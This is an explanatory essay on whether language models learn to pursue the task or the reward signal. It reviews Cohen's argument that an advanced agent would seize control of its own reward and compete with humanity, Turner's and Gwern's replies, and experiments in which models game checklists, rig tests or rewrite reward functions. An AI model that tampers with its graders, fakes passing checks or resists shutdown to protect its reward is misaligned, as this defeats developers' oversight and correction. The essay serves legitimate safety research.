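# Whether pretrained language models learn to pursue the task or the reward signal

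## What are the distal and proximal hypotheses about reward?

Reinforcement learning trains a program by scoring its actions with a number, called the reward, and changing the program so that actions like the high-scoring ones become more frequent. Designers choose rewards to stand for something they want, such as a won game or a working piece of code. But the program receives only the number, and two explanations of that number can fit its experience equally well. The *distal hypothesis* is that reward depends on an outcome in the world, such as the code working. The *proximal hypothesis* is that reward depends on the signal that arrives, whatever produced it.

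*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that a very capable agent facing this ambiguity would settle on the proximal hypothesis and then take control of its own reward. The argument assumes that the agent does not begin with an overwhelming bias toward the outcome. Language models such as ChatGPT and Claude first learn to predict a vast amount of human writing, so they begin reward training with human ideas of what tasks are for, and of exams, examiners and cheating. It is not obvious whether these models satisfy the assumption.

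### Reward, policy and pretraining

In reinforcement learning, an *agent* (the program) takes in observations, picks actions and receives rewards. Its *policy* is the rule that assigns a probability to each action in each situation. The standard aim is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward, often with later rewards counting for somewhat less than earlier ones. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) illustrates the process with a thermostat whose target is 70°F. At first the policy is close to random, so the heater goes on and off regardless of the temperature and the room swings between hot and cold. Heating a cold room earns more reward than heating a warm one, so over many trials the policy moves toward heating the room only when it is cold, without anyone having programmed that rule.

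Language models are first *pretrained* to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in large amounts of mostly human text. A pretrained model already works as a policy because it gives a probability to every possible continuation of a prompt. Reinforcement learning then adjusts this policy instead of starting from a random one. Lambert describes the pretrained model as a strong *prior*, meaning the weight that a hypothesis or a way of acting has before reinforcement learning begins.

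In the simplest setup for language models, an episode is one prompt *x* and one answer *y*, and the whole answer gets a single reward *r(x, y)*. Training increases the average of *r(x, y)*, usually minus a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Agents that write and run code over many steps have longer episodes, but the principle is the same.

The reward usually comes from either human preferences or an automatic check. In the first case, people compare pairs of answers, a second model (the *reward model*) learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and its predictions serve as the reward. According to Lambert, the reward model for InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from around the time of the first ChatGPT, learned from comparisons on about 33,000 prompts, and the reinforcement learning that followed used about 31,000. In the second case, called *verifiable reward*, a program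 compares a mathematical answer with the known solution, or runs code against unit tests (small programs that each check one behaviour). The reward is usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure (*DéjàQ*, 2026).

A test program cannot be flattered, as *What Broke & Why* (2026) puts it, whereas a learned reward model is an approximation with errors that the policy can exploit. But most open-ended helpfulness tasks have no test program, so some developers now use rubrics for them. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes rubrics as lists of explicit criteria that another language model judges one at a time, after which a formula combines the results into one number. *Grader* here means whatever does the scoring, whether a test suite, a reward model, another language model or a person.

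A single language model is often trained with several graders. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, went through a large run of reinforcement learning on checkable problems and later a mixed run that added preference-based reward models. Leading models in 2026 go through many such rounds. The reward signal for a language model has therefore come from a changing set of sources, which makes it messier than the one in the thought experiment that follows.

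### The magic box

Cohen and his co-authors explained their central example in an article for The Conversation. In it, a magic box always correctly displays how good the world is, as a number between 0 and 1, and the designers want an agent to raise that number. This setup removes the familiar worry that designers might reward the wrong thing.

The designers cannot simply program the agent to "make the world better." In *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, Cohen points out that an agent's program works with actions and observations, and that nobody has a convincing way to turn that phrase into a rule for choosing among the actions, though he does not think it impossible. So the designers point a camera at the box, run software that reads the digits in the image, and send the result to the computer, where the agent's program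 treats it as reward.

After a while the agent has a record of past rewards. Because nothing has ever blocked the camera's view, every reward matched both the number on the box and the number the camera recorded. Two hypotheses therefore fit the record perfectly: reward is the number on the box, or reward is the number the camera records. More data of the same kind will never separate them, because their predictions differ only in situations that have not come up yet.

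The two hypotheses lead to very different behavior, though. An agent that acts on the first has to improve the world to raise the number on the box, because the box is assumed to be accurate, while an agent that acts on the second only has to put a 1 in front of the camera.

The agent can test the two hypotheses with a sheet of paper. If the box shows 0.4 and the agent puts a sheet with 0.9 written on it between the box and the camera, the distal hypothesis predicts a reward of 0.4 and the proximal hypothesis predicts 0.9. The software reads 0.9 from the camera, so the agent receives a reward of 0.9. Past rewards then no longer all match the number on the box, and a reward-maximising agent focuses on what the camera sees.

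No arrangement of paper could refute the proximal hypothesis, because that would take a reward that differed from what the camera saw, and the wiring cannot deliver one. A fault further along the wire might, but that would only favour a hypothesis about something still closer to the agent, such as "reward is the number that comes down the wire". Cohen and colleagues put the general point in terms of a message and its referent. The agent may conclude that sending the reward was itself what pleased the designers, and "no observation can refute that".

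The experiment shows only which event changes the number. It does not show that the designers meant the camera's number, and an agent that cared about the state of the world for its own sake could run the same test, learn the same fact and carry on as before. The step from "this is what produces reward" to "this is what to pursue" comes from assuming that the agent picks actions to maximise reward, which is true by construction for the idealised agent in the paper.

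One of Cohen's interviewers suggested holding up the paper a few times during training and telling the agent that those rewards do not count. Cohen replied by imagining a button that marks a reward as void. The distal hypothesis would not change, and the proximal one would become "reward is what the camera sees, as long as nobody has pressed the button", which is slightly more complicated but fits all the data just as well. He allowed that enough such changes might make the proximal hypothesis too complicated for an agent ever to adopt, and said he would like people to find out whether that can work. So any remedy would have to change how plausible each hypothesis is before the evidence comes in, because the evidence fits both equally well.

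The terms come from the problem of distal content in philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of seeing a chair across the room. Your perception represents the chair rather than the light coming off it or the pattern of firing in your retinas, and a theory of perception has to explain why.

### The six assumptions

The magic box shows only that an agent *could* end up pursuing the signal. To argue that a very advanced one probably would, and that this would be disastrous, Cohen and colleagues need six assumptions. Cohen goes through them one by one in a follow-up essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, and in the interview. In plain words they are:

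1. **The agent forms hypotheses at least as well as a person does**, including hypotheses about where reward comes from. Cohen imagines an agent that plays a long series of unfamiliar video games, fifty rounds each. It cannot do well in the early rounds of a game without working out what earns points there.
2. **The agent plans rationally under uncertainty and sees the value of finding things out.** If one hypothesis is a billion times likelier than its rival and only five more rewards are at stake, a test is a waste of effort. If the two are comparable and the future is long, a cheap test is worth running. Cohen has designed a theoretical agent, a very pessimistic one, that breaks this assumption, so he does not treat it as inevitable.
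3. **The agent does not start with a large bias against the proximal hypothesis and in favour of the distal one.**
4. **Experiments that separate the two hypotheses are possible and cheap.** A sheet of paper costs little. For an agent that cares only about the next few rewards, even a small experiment might cost too much.
5. **If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with a wide enough range of actions can probably manage it.** The achievement that matters here is gaining enough power to control the reward permanently. One way to break the assumption would be to seal the agent and its human operator in a room together until the episode ends.
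6. **A sufficiently advanced agent can beat a weaker one in any contest that it is possible to win.**

The first four assumptions cover the agent's test with the sheet of paper and its result. The other two explain why a preference for the signal would lead to catastrophe. An agent whose goal is for its camera to see a 1 forever can always make that slightly more certain by spending more energy on protection, whether against asteroids or against people who might switch it off, so it competes with humanity for every available resource. Cohen limits this claim to "sufficiently advanced" agents, meaning those able to take over the world if they tried, and doesn't extend it to AI that merely matches people. Whether a language model plans far enough ahead for the argument to apply is a separate question from which hypothesis it favours.

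### Chess, and the bias that would break the argument

Cohen himself gives a case where the third assumption fails, that of a program that has only ever observed chessboards and played chess. The distal hypothesis is that the world is a chessboard and that winning brings reward. The proximal hypothesis is that the world is a planet called Earth, where a computer is simulating a chess game, and that reward comes from the memory cell in which the computer records who won. The proximal hypothesis takes far more to specify, and nothing on the board is evidence for it. A rational agent would give it so little weight that testing it would be pointless. Testing it would also be very hard, since the program can affect the outside world only by moving its pieces, perhaps in a pattern that sends a message to whoever is watching.

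Cohen would say that this program "believes that reward comes from winning at chess". Other researchers would say that it just wants to win at chess, and would find talk of its beliefs about reward misleading. Cohen considers the two descriptions equivalent, but prefers his own because it shows that something must have given the agent an enormous bias toward the outcome for it to pursue that outcome and never consider the signal. Some of his critics go further and deny that trained models receive or represent reward at all. When that dispute is not the subject, it is simpler to describe behaviour. An *outcome-directed* model chooses actions for the result that the task asks for, and a *signal-directed* or *reward-seeking* model chooses actions that it believes the grader or the reward process will score highly.

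The chess program is safe because it knows nothing about the real world, and Cohen doubts that useful agents will be so ignorant. Most economically valuable work happens in the real world, so an agent that does it needs a detailed model of that world, including computers and cameras. With such a model, the agent needs to add very little to represent the hypothesis that reward is what the camera sees. Narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, do valuable work inside a toy world, but Cohen expects this exception to matter less over time because a very advanced agent could identify the useful toy problems itself. More generally, he argues that dogmatism, which is dismissing without evidence an idea that others find reasonable, tends to make people less competent, so a highly competent agent is unlikely to be dogmatic.

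In the essay, he gave a 25% chance that the assumption fails for at least 35% of the very advanced agents that people build without trying to avoid his argument, and a 3% chance that it fails for at least 90% of such agents. He says he deliberately tilted these figures toward optimism.

Cohen expected developers to build advanced agents on top of pretrained models of the world, and he counted this in favour of his assumption because pretraining would make the proximal hypothesis easy to represent. That seems right. A language model has absorbed many descriptions of test suites, exam marking and reinforcement learning itself, so it cannot be safe in the way that the chess program is. But the same text also describes people fixing bugs because they want the bugs gone, so pretraining makes that way of acting easy to represent too. Cohen's assumption is about the relative weight of the two hypotheses,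 and the ease of representing one of them does not determine that weight. If a language model breaks the assumption, it will be because it starts with a heavy weight on doing the task, even though it knows that graders exist.

The interview gives an example closer to a pretrained language model: a chatbot assistant whose user sometimes types "perfect, that's great". Cohen supposes that the chatbot's only idea of reward is receiving words like these. This is a huge bias about what reward is, but the chatbot may still allow for many causes of those words, including interference with the channel that carries them. A strong prior therefore protects the designers only if it favours the right idea of reward, and one that favours signs of approval would not solve the problem.

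### From intention to weight update

There are more steps between what a designer wants and what training does to a model than the box and the camera suggest. Two invented examples illustrate six steps worth distinguishing.

| Step | A coding task | A chat answer |
|---|---|---|
| The designer's intention | Software that people can rely on | Users who come away better informed |
| The task's outcome | The function handles every date correctly | The user has sound advice about a medicine |
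| The checks | Twenty unit tests run on the function | A reward model processes the answer |
| The grader's verdict | All tests passed | A high predicted preference |
| The stored number | 1, in the training computer's memory | 0.87, in the training computer's memory |
| The weight update | The model's parameters shift so that answers like this one become likelier | The same |

Any link in this chain can fail. The outcome may not match the intention because the designer described the task badly. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) starts from a version of this problem. Developers often cannot write a reward function that exactly captures what they intend, so they train on a proxy and hope that a higher proxy reward brings a higher true one. The checks may not capture the outcome, as when a function passes all twenty tests but still fails on leap years. A model with access to the test script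 could make it report a pass whatever the code does, so the verdict would no longer depend on the checks. With more access, the model could overwrite the stored number.

The distal hypothesis is that the model pursues the task's outcome. The proximal hypothesis is that it pursues the signal, which can mean any of the last three steps: the verdict, the stored number or the weight update. People who discuss reward-seeking do not always say which they mean, and the choice affects what behavior to expect. A model that aims at the verdict will produce whatever it thinks the grader likes. One that aims at the stored number has a reason to break into the training computer, and one that aims at the weight update would try to steer how training changes it. In ordinary training, all three aims lead to the same answer. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi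 and Hutter, 2021) described one such ambiguity before the magic box appeared. An agent could model its reward as what the operator gives or as what the computer has stored, and both models fit the past if nobody has tampered with the memory.

The checks fall between the intended outcome and the reward signal. A model that aims to make the tests pass is no longer aiming for the outcome, but it need not represent a grader or a score, and different researchers will classify it differently.

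For language models, the clear line of sight between box and camera corresponds to a grader that rewards what the designers intended. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) stress that under such a grader, a model that pursues the grader's judgment behaves identically to one that pursues the intended objective. High scores in training therefore cannot show which model a developer has. The analogy is less secure in one respect, because the agent in front of the magic box observes its reward and can reason about it. In ordinary training, a language model produces an answer, a separate program scores it, and an optimizer changes the weights, but the score usually does not appear in the text the model reads.

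## Can a language model hold a hypothesis about its reward at all?

A language model that never reads its score cannot run the test with the sheet of paper the way Cohen's agent does. The reward affects it only through the optimizer's changes to its weights.

### What the reward does in training

Reinforcement learning for language models mostly uses *policy-gradient* methods, such as the algorithm PPO. In the simplest version, the optimizer changes the weights *θ* by

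Δ*θ* = *α* · (*r* − *b*) · ∇ log *π*(*y* | *x*)

Here *π*(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model gives answer *y* to prompt *x*, and ∇ log *π*(*y* | *x*) is the change in the weights that raises this probability fastest. The reward is *r*, the baseline *b* is often the average reward of several answers to the same prompt, and *α* sets the step size. The update makes answers that score above the baseline more likely and those that score below it less likely.

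The reward appears in this formula only as a multiplier. A 1 for working code multiplies the gradient by the same amount as a 1 for a test script that the model has rigged to report a pass, so the optimizer can no more distinguish the task from the signal than the agent in front of the magic box could. But the gradient itself depends on how the model arrived at its answer. If two models write the same correct function, one through computations that track what the user needs and the other through computations that track what the tests will check, both get a 1, and the optimizer strengthens different computations in each. Training can therefore entrench either aim without comparing the two.

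This weakens one step of the reward-seizure argument and changes another. Cohen's agent experiments because it can use the result later, but a model that never sees its score learns nothing from an experiment during the episode. The optimizer can strengthen only the answers that the model produces. A model that never tries to rig the test script during training is never rewarded for doing so, even if it could describe the trick when asked. If it does try and the trick is rewarded, the trick becomes more likely, whether or not the model had any view about where reward comes from.

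A language model can still have beliefs about how developers compute its reward, based on text it has read, but it has no evidence from its own rewards. Unlike Cohen's idealized agent, it also need not act on the hypothesis about reward that it finds most likely.

### Turner's trash-collecting robot

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued from this mechanism that trained agents will probably not make reward their main aim. He calls an agent a *reward optimizer* if it gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. An agent can fit this definition without explicitly representing reward. Turner later added that the essay concerns *model-free* policy-gradient methods, in which the training algorithm adjusts actions directly, without planning with a model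 of the environment.

His example is a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever the robot puts trash in a trash can. Each press strengthens the computations that were active at the time, such as recognizing trash and grabbing it. Turner suggests replacing the word "reward", which has overtones of pleasure, with "cognition-updater". Suppose the robot works out what the button does and considers pressing it. It can predict that doing so would make it more likely to press the button again, but its past updates strengthened computations about trash, so nothing in the robot favors that result. A robot that steers toward tidy rooms even has a reason to leave the button alone, because a few presses might turn it into a robot that no longer tidies. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the essay, remarked that the robot might still seek power over the button, to stop anyone from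 changing its aims rather than to get reward.

Training selects for high reward, but Turner argues that this need not produce agents that want reward, because training selects equally for whatever goes along with it. If an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then selecting for reward selects just as strongly for reaching the goal and for reaching red things. Similarly, evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but few people make that their aim. Ringer's *Models Don't "Get Reward"* makes a similar point with an example from dog breeding. Someone who tells 100 dogs to sit, breeds the ones that do and kills the rest will eventually have a dog that sits on command, without ever having given a dog a treat.

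Theorems also prove that some learning algorithms end up with the policy that earns the most reward. Turner thinks these theorems are irrelevant to real agents because they assume an agent that explores everything. If they did apply, he argues, a sufficiently rewarding drug on the other side of the world would force a person to travel there and take it. He grants that an agent that happens to hit the button early in training would hit it more often afterwards, and he advises keeping the button away from the agent until it can foresee the effect of pressing it.

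The essay makes two claims, and the first is much more secure than the second. The first is that reward works by strengthening computations, which is what the formula describes, at least for the algorithms Turner has in mind. The second is that trained agents will seldom aim at reward. This is a prediction about which computations exist to be strengthened, and it can't be derived from the formula. Turner describes how it could go the other way. A person who eats pizza while thinking about friends strengthens thoughts about friends, but a person who thinks "this pizza is going to be so rewarding" strengthens thoughts about reward. He asked why an agent early in training would think about reward any more than about the color of the walls. That is a good question about a robot that starts from nothing, but it has less force for a model that has read about graders, as Turner has since conceded.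 The argument about the button is limited in a similar way, because the robot avoids the button to protect an aim it already has, and this doesn't explain which aim training would instill first.

### Cohen's two replies

Cohen answered both essays in his interview with Hear This Idea. In his first reply, he set aside the word "reward" and asked how an agent finds out what to do. In his example, an agent playing a series of unfamiliar video games has to treat some observation, such as the score on the screen, as evidence about its goal. Cohen considers that enough to make the score a reward, whether or not an optimizer uses the same number. The score also reaches the agent through some physical process, so the agent can interfere with it.

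This applies to language models more often than the mechanics of training suggest. A coding agent runs the unit tests, reads how many passed, edits the code and runs them again. A chatbot reads a complaint and tries a different answer. The test count and the complaint need not be the training reward, but the model uses both to learn what it should be doing. But a prompt often states the goal outright, and language models follow written instructions well enough to depend on a score much less than the video-game player does.

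A model can rely on a score without making it the goal. A thermometer stuck at 25°C is useless to a gardener trying to keep a greenhouse warm. Similarly, an agent that treats the score as evidence about the task has a reason to keep the score accurate, and only an agent that treats the score as the goal gains by faking it. So Cohen's reply explains how a language model could come to face the choice between the two hypotheses during a task, but not which one it would choose.

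Cohen's second reply concerns systems that would maximize reward far better than any person. He asked, "is that really going to happen without trying?" He makes an exception for narrow systems like the chess program. He rejects evolution as a counterexample because he considers it a slow and fairly dumb optimizer that is shaped only by lives people actually live. Sperm banks are too recent for people to have evolved adaptations to them. A training algorithm with a model of the world could simulate sperm banks in advance and adjust the policy, and Cohen expects future algorithms to discard policies that earn less reward much faster than evolution does.

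This reply is strongest when the grader makes mistakes, because a model that aims at the grader's verdict can then outscore one that aims at the task. When the grader is accurate, a model's success is good evidence that it is trying to do something, but poor evidence of what it is trying to do. The point about simulated situations also depends on training that uses them, but the basic policy-gradient loop scores only what the model has actually produced.

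Perhaps more important in practice, Cohen noted that an agent unable to see its reward once deployed cannot correct a wrong guess about its goal. He expects such agents to be of limited use in some settings. If so, developers have a commercial reason to show models their rewards, which would restore a condition his argument depends on.

### Gwern's reply

The writer Gwern Branwen argued that even a simple training algorithm, with no model of the environment and no plans, can produce a network that plans for reward. He imagines a choice between two levers, only one of which gives a reward. A network that receives no input and is trained while the left lever gives the reward keeps choosing left after the levers swap. It has learned a habit, as Turner would predict. A second network, trained by the same method, has a memory and receives the history of its rewards, and the levers swap from time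 to time during its training. After a swap, it pulls the wrong lever a few times and then switches to the other, although its weights stay fixed. Researchers call this *meta-reinforcement learning* because the network learns a procedure for learning from reward.

The experimental evidence goes back to *Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016), which trained a small recurrent network (one that carries information from step to step) on 20,000 episodes. In each episode the network had 100 pulls on two levers with new, randomly chosen odds of reward, and after each pull it received that action and its reward as input. With its weights then frozen, the network did better on 300 new episodes than Thompson sampling and UCB, two standard algorithms for such problems, but worse than the Gittins index, which is optimal here. Without the reward input, it performed at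 chance.

They also used a task designed to distinguish habit from planning, and the network learned to plan. *Been There, Done That* (2018) calls this "a remarkable result", given that the training method was purely model-free. In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and Chen (2016) likewise fed rewards to a recurrent network, and it performed nearly as well as the best human-designed algorithms on new small-scale problems.

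So Gwern is right that a model-free training method does not guarantee a network that ignores reward. But these networks received their rewards as input, and they faced long series of tasks in which they could learn what to do only from the reward. Neither is true of most language-model training. The lever problem also has no task separate from the reward, so it cannot test Turner's criterion, which is whether a network would give up one for the other. Gwern thinks the answer depends on the details of the system, its data and the amount of computation available. He also notes that an algorithm that plans for reward can train a network that only follows habits.

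Some researchers now create these conditions for language models on purpose. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gave Qwen3-4B, a small open model, up to three attempts at the same task. After each failed attempt the model wrote a reflection, which stayed in its context along with its earlier attempts. Success on a later attempt also counted toward the reward for earlier ones, at a discount, so the model could be rewarded for exploring first. Success rates were higher than with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same number of attempts, by 11 percentage points on the puzzle game Sokoban, 14 on Minesweeper and 19 on a simulated shopping site. *MAGE* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also keeps past episodes and reflections in context, and trains the model to maximize the reward of the final episode. Methods like these teach a model to use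 feedback about its performance, but an outcome-directed model would use such feedback too, so the gains are weak evidence of which aim the model has.

### Three places where the hypothesis could sit

"This model holds the proximal hypothesis" could mean three different things. First, the model may make an *inference in context*. It reads the prompt, some test output or a list of past scores, works out what earns a high score and acts on that. The ability to do this is in the weights, but the conclusion lasts only as long as the context, and a different prompt can lead to a different conclusion. Cohen's video-game player and Gwern's lever-puller both hold their hypotheses this way.

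It could also mean that the model has a *lasting motivation in the weights*, a disposition to find out what the grader rewards and produce it, on many kinds of task and even when the prompt mentions no grader. The reward-seizure argument depends on something like this, because an agent that plans over long periods to protect its reward has to keep that aim from one situation to the next. Højmark and colleagues look for this motivation by changing what a model believes about its graders and checking whether its behavior changes to match.

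The model could instead be imitating characters from its training text, which is full of students who study only for the exam, salespeople who game their targets and fictional robots that crave reward. A prompt that resembles their stories may lead the model to act like them. Its actions can do the same damage as those of a model with a lasting motive, but changing its role or setting might be enough to stop them.

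A single instance of cheating could come from any of the three. One can also turn into another, since reinforcement learning that repeatedly rewards an inference or a role may make it permanent.

### What models do with rewards they can see

Inference in context is the easiest of these to study, because an experimenter can write any reward into the prompt. Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) did this in *Reward Is Enough* with the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. GPT-4.1 attempted each of 100 problems 50 times, with its earlier attempts and their rewards in the prompt. A second copy of GPT-4.1 provided the rewards by rating, on a scale from 0 to 3, how likely the numbers remaining after each step were to reach 24. The model solved 90% of the problems at least once, compared with 49% when the researchers sampled independent attempts and used a perfect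 checker to pick the best. Performance fell when they set every reward to zero.

In another test, Song and colleagues asked the model for the abstracts of papers published after its training data ended, so it could not recall them. Independent attempts soon stopped improving, while attempts with visible rewards kept improving over 200 rounds. They also examined 2,048 attention heads in Qwen3-32B (components that determine which earlier text the model draws on). In 597 of them, attention to an earlier answer varied significantly with that answer's reward. About 5%, or roughly 100 heads, would be expected by chance.

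Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, separated the effect of the rewards from the effect of seeing the earlier attempts. They let Qwen-3.5-9B accumulate attempts at programming problems and at ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science. They then flipped the rewards so that the worst attempts carried the best scores, replaced them with random values, or removed them. The model improved almost as much in every case. In a second experiment, six models each saw five fixed attempts at 60 programming problems, which makes 360 pairs of model and problem:

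| Result | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No improvement over answering without the attempts | 213 | 59.2% |
| Improvement, but false rewards worked at least as well | 133 | 36.9% |
| Improvement, and true rewards worked best | 14 | 3.9% |

Ties went into the middle row, so a problem on which true and false rewards led to the same score could not count as sensitive to reward. The third experiment avoids this difficulty by measuring how much more likely the model became to repeat an attempt after being shown it. For the lowest-scoring attempt, the log-probability per token rose by 0.416 with no reward shown. Adding a reward, true or flipped, changed increases like this one by at most 0.058, about 14% as much. The changes went in the direction that reinforcement learning would predict, so the rewards did affect the model. But even when every earlier attempt was shown with a reward of zero,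 the model still reproduced one of them about 27% of the time, compared with about 30% under the true rewards and 16% when it was shown no attempts.

The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. In the Game of 24, a rating after every step shows where the model went wrong, and in the abstract-guessing test the score is the only source of new information, but an earlier attempt at a programming problem is useful even without a score. Setting all rewards to zero is also different from removing them, because a zero on the Game of 24 scale marks a promising step as hopeless. Size may matter too, since Kwon and colleagues tested open models of 4 to 9 billion parameters and mid-range commercial ones, none of them close to the leading models of 2026. Their results look much more like copying than like Cohen's agent weighing hypotheses. Where rewards did help, as in Song's experiments,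 they helped the model do the task, which both hypotheses predict.

Telling whether a model pursues the task or the reward requires a visible reward that diverges from the task. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) used small grid games in which the reward the agent perceives differs from a hidden measure of what the designers intended. The models were told nothing about the goal, which makes the reward an important clue to what the game is about. In a boat race with arrow tiles that give reward, GPT-5-mini stepped on and off a single tile, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps. Qwen also earned more visible reward, 24.07 against 9.43, so GPT-5-mini was poor at collecting the signal, and the scores do not fit a reading in which it pursued the signal while Qwen pursued the outcome. In another game, a shortcut carries a penalty only while a supervisor is present.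 Every model preferred the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there, though a competent reward-seeker would have checked. These failures look more like shortsightedness than like a considered view of where reward comes from.

Clearer cases come from older models that had both a visible reward and an explicit request to do better. In *Honesty to Subterfuge*, McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024) gave OpenAI models a task in which the only way to earn a high reward was to edit a checklist so that unfinished research looked finished. GPT-4o-mini never did so in 10,000 single attempts. When the researchers showed it its low reward, asked it to reflect and let it try again, it edited the checklist in 2% of runs, and more capable models did so in up to 97%. The weights stayed the same, so this was specification gaming by inference in context. On the hardest task, where the models could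 rewrite the reward function, reflection alone never led to tampering.

McKee-Reid and colleagues then trained GPT-4o-mini on the high-scoring attempts it had found through reflection, over a series of such tasks, and tested the trained model without reflection. In two of three training runs, the model occasionally rewrote its reward function, which it never did after training on ordinary single attempts. Training had at least partly put into the weights a strategy that the model first inferred in context. The experiment was small and the tampering very rare. Only gaming could earn a high reward on these tasks, so every training example showed gaming.

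## How much weight does pretraining give to each hypothesis?

Cohen's third assumption is that the agent has no large bias toward the outcome, but it does not specify how large is too large. For an idealized agent, simple arithmetic gives the threshold, which depends on how far ahead the agent plans.

### How strong the bias would have to be

Let *D* be the distal hypothesis, *P* the proximal one, and *h* the agent's record of past actions, observations and rewards. Bayes' rule gives the odds between them once the agent has seen the record:

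Pr(*P* | *h*) / Pr(*D* | *h*) = [Pr(*h* | *P*) / Pr(*h* | *D*)] × [Pr(*P*) / Pr(*D*)]

As long as nobody interferes with the signal, *P* and *D* predict every recorded reward equally well. The first fraction on the right therefore equals 1, and the odds do not change, even after ten million rewards.

The relative weight of the two hypotheses therefore depends on their prior odds. A common prior for idealized agents favors simplicity. A hypothesis that takes *ℓ* bits to write as a program gets a weight of 2<sup>−*ℓ*</sup>, so each additional bit halves its weight. If the proximal hypothesis needs *k* more bits than the distal one, the odds in its favor are 2<sup>−*k*</sup> to 1. Ten extra bits make it about a thousand times less likely than the distal hypothesis, and twenty make it about a million times less likely.

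An agent can still have good reason to test an unlikely hypothesis. Let *p* be the probability of the proximal hypothesis, *G* the extra reward that the agent would collect over its remaining life if the hypothesis is true and it finds out, and *c* the reward it gives up by running the test. On average the test pays when

*p* × *G* > *c*

If *G* = 10,000 and *c* = 1, ten extra bits of complexity make *p* about 1 in 1,025 and the expected gain about 9.8, so the agent should run the test. With twenty extra bits, the expected gain is only about 0.01, so the agent should not run it. The break-even point is a little over 13 bits. More generally, it is close to log₂(*G*/*c*), so doubling *G*/*c* offsets about one more bit of complexity.

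In the pointless test that Cohen described, the odds are a billion to one and five rewards are still to come. If running the test means giving up one reward, the expected gain is too small by a factor of 200 million. But a billion to one is only about 30 bits. An agent that hoped to collect one reward every second for a million years would have roughly 3 × 10<sup>13</sup> rewards at stake, and it would run the same test against a bias of up to almost 45 bits. Discounting makes the test much less worthwhile. If each reward counts for 1% less than the one before it, the whole future is worth 100 rewards, and a bias of seven bits is enough to make the test not worth running.

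The argument does not require the two hypotheses to start out equally plausible. The proximal hypothesis only needs enough weight to matter given the agent's horizon, so the argument can still apply when the distal hypothesis is considered a thousand times likelier. The void button that Cohen discussed on Hear This Idea helps only if designers can add bits in favor of the distal hypothesis faster than a longer horizon offsets them.

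The calculation is crude because it treats *c* as only the small cost of a sheet of paper. If a test might alert developers who would then retrain the agent or switch it off, *c* should also include that risk, which could easily be the largest part.

### What human text makes cheap

The number of extra bits needed to specify the proximal hypothesis depends on what the learner can already describe. A pretrained language model, unlike the chess program, can already describe computers and graders, so it needs few extra bits, as Cohen argued.

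The distal hypothesis is also simple to specify, because "do what the prompt asks" is a very short rule for a system that understands prompts. The rule covers almost any task because the prompt supplies the details. Human text also contains many examples of it, such as one person on a forum explaining to another how to stop a tap from dripping. To predict text like this, a model has to represent what the task requires, but it seldom has to represent anyone who checks the result, because the text usually includes no such person.

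Unfortunately, "produce what the examiner will accept" is just as short and general. Mark schemes, advice on getting past résumé filters and guides to search-engine ranking all illustrate it, and machine-learning papers describe it explicitly. For some tasks it is even simpler, since "these twenty tests pass" is easier to specify than "the function handles every date correctly", so *k* could be close to zero or negative. A training prompt with a scoring rule also looks much more like an exam question than a forum post, and may prompt exam-taking habits.

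I doubt that counting documents could show how much weight pretraining gives to each hypothesis, and description length is only a proxy for how easily a neural network learns something.

Turner has moved some way toward Cohen's view here. In 2022 he argued, in part, that for reward to become a system's main goal, that goal would probably have to form early in reinforcement learning, when the system would not yet know that reward exists. People similarly come to value their friends long before they learn that the brain has a reward system. In 2025 he withdrew this argument for language models, which begin reinforcement learning already knowing what reward is and what it would mean to optimize it. Thoughts about reward can therefore be present from the start, and training can strengthen them.

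He gave two more reasons why he had come to think reward optimization was more likely. First, it now seems easy to make a language model prioritize reward, perhaps just by telling it to. Second, a model may learn from its training text the stereotype that smart AIs always seek reward, come to see itself as a smart AI, and behave accordingly.

The concession is mostly about which thoughts are available, not how much weight they have. Turner still predicts that standard reinforcement learning will not spontaneously produce a reward optimizer in his sense. But researchers can test the idea about stereotypes by changing the text about AI that a model is given and observing how its behavior changes.

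### Changing what a model reads about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The models differed only in the AI-related text in their training data. One was trained on ordinary web text. For another, a filter removed documents that discussed AI or portrayed non-human intelligences as sinister, about 9% of the pretraining data. The remaining two were trained on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems face high-stakes choices. In one set the systems behave well, and in the other they deceive people, grab resources or avoid being shut down.

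The test was a set of 4,174 short scenarios, each with an aligned action and a misaligned one that would help an AI with almost any goal of its own. Language models had written thousands of synthetic documents around each of the scenarios drawn from articles. They had written none for the scenarios drawn from textbooks. The models chose the misaligned action at these rates:

| Text about AI in the training data | Article scenarios | Textbook scenarios |
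|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

A model that answered at random would score 50%, so neither the model trained on ordinary text nor the one trained with extra bad examples leaned much either way. The 6% is striking because no document had covered those scenarios. Stories of misbehavior, by contrast, added six points on the scenarios they covered and nothing on the rest. Synthetic documents produced large changes even when they were confined to the last 1% of training.

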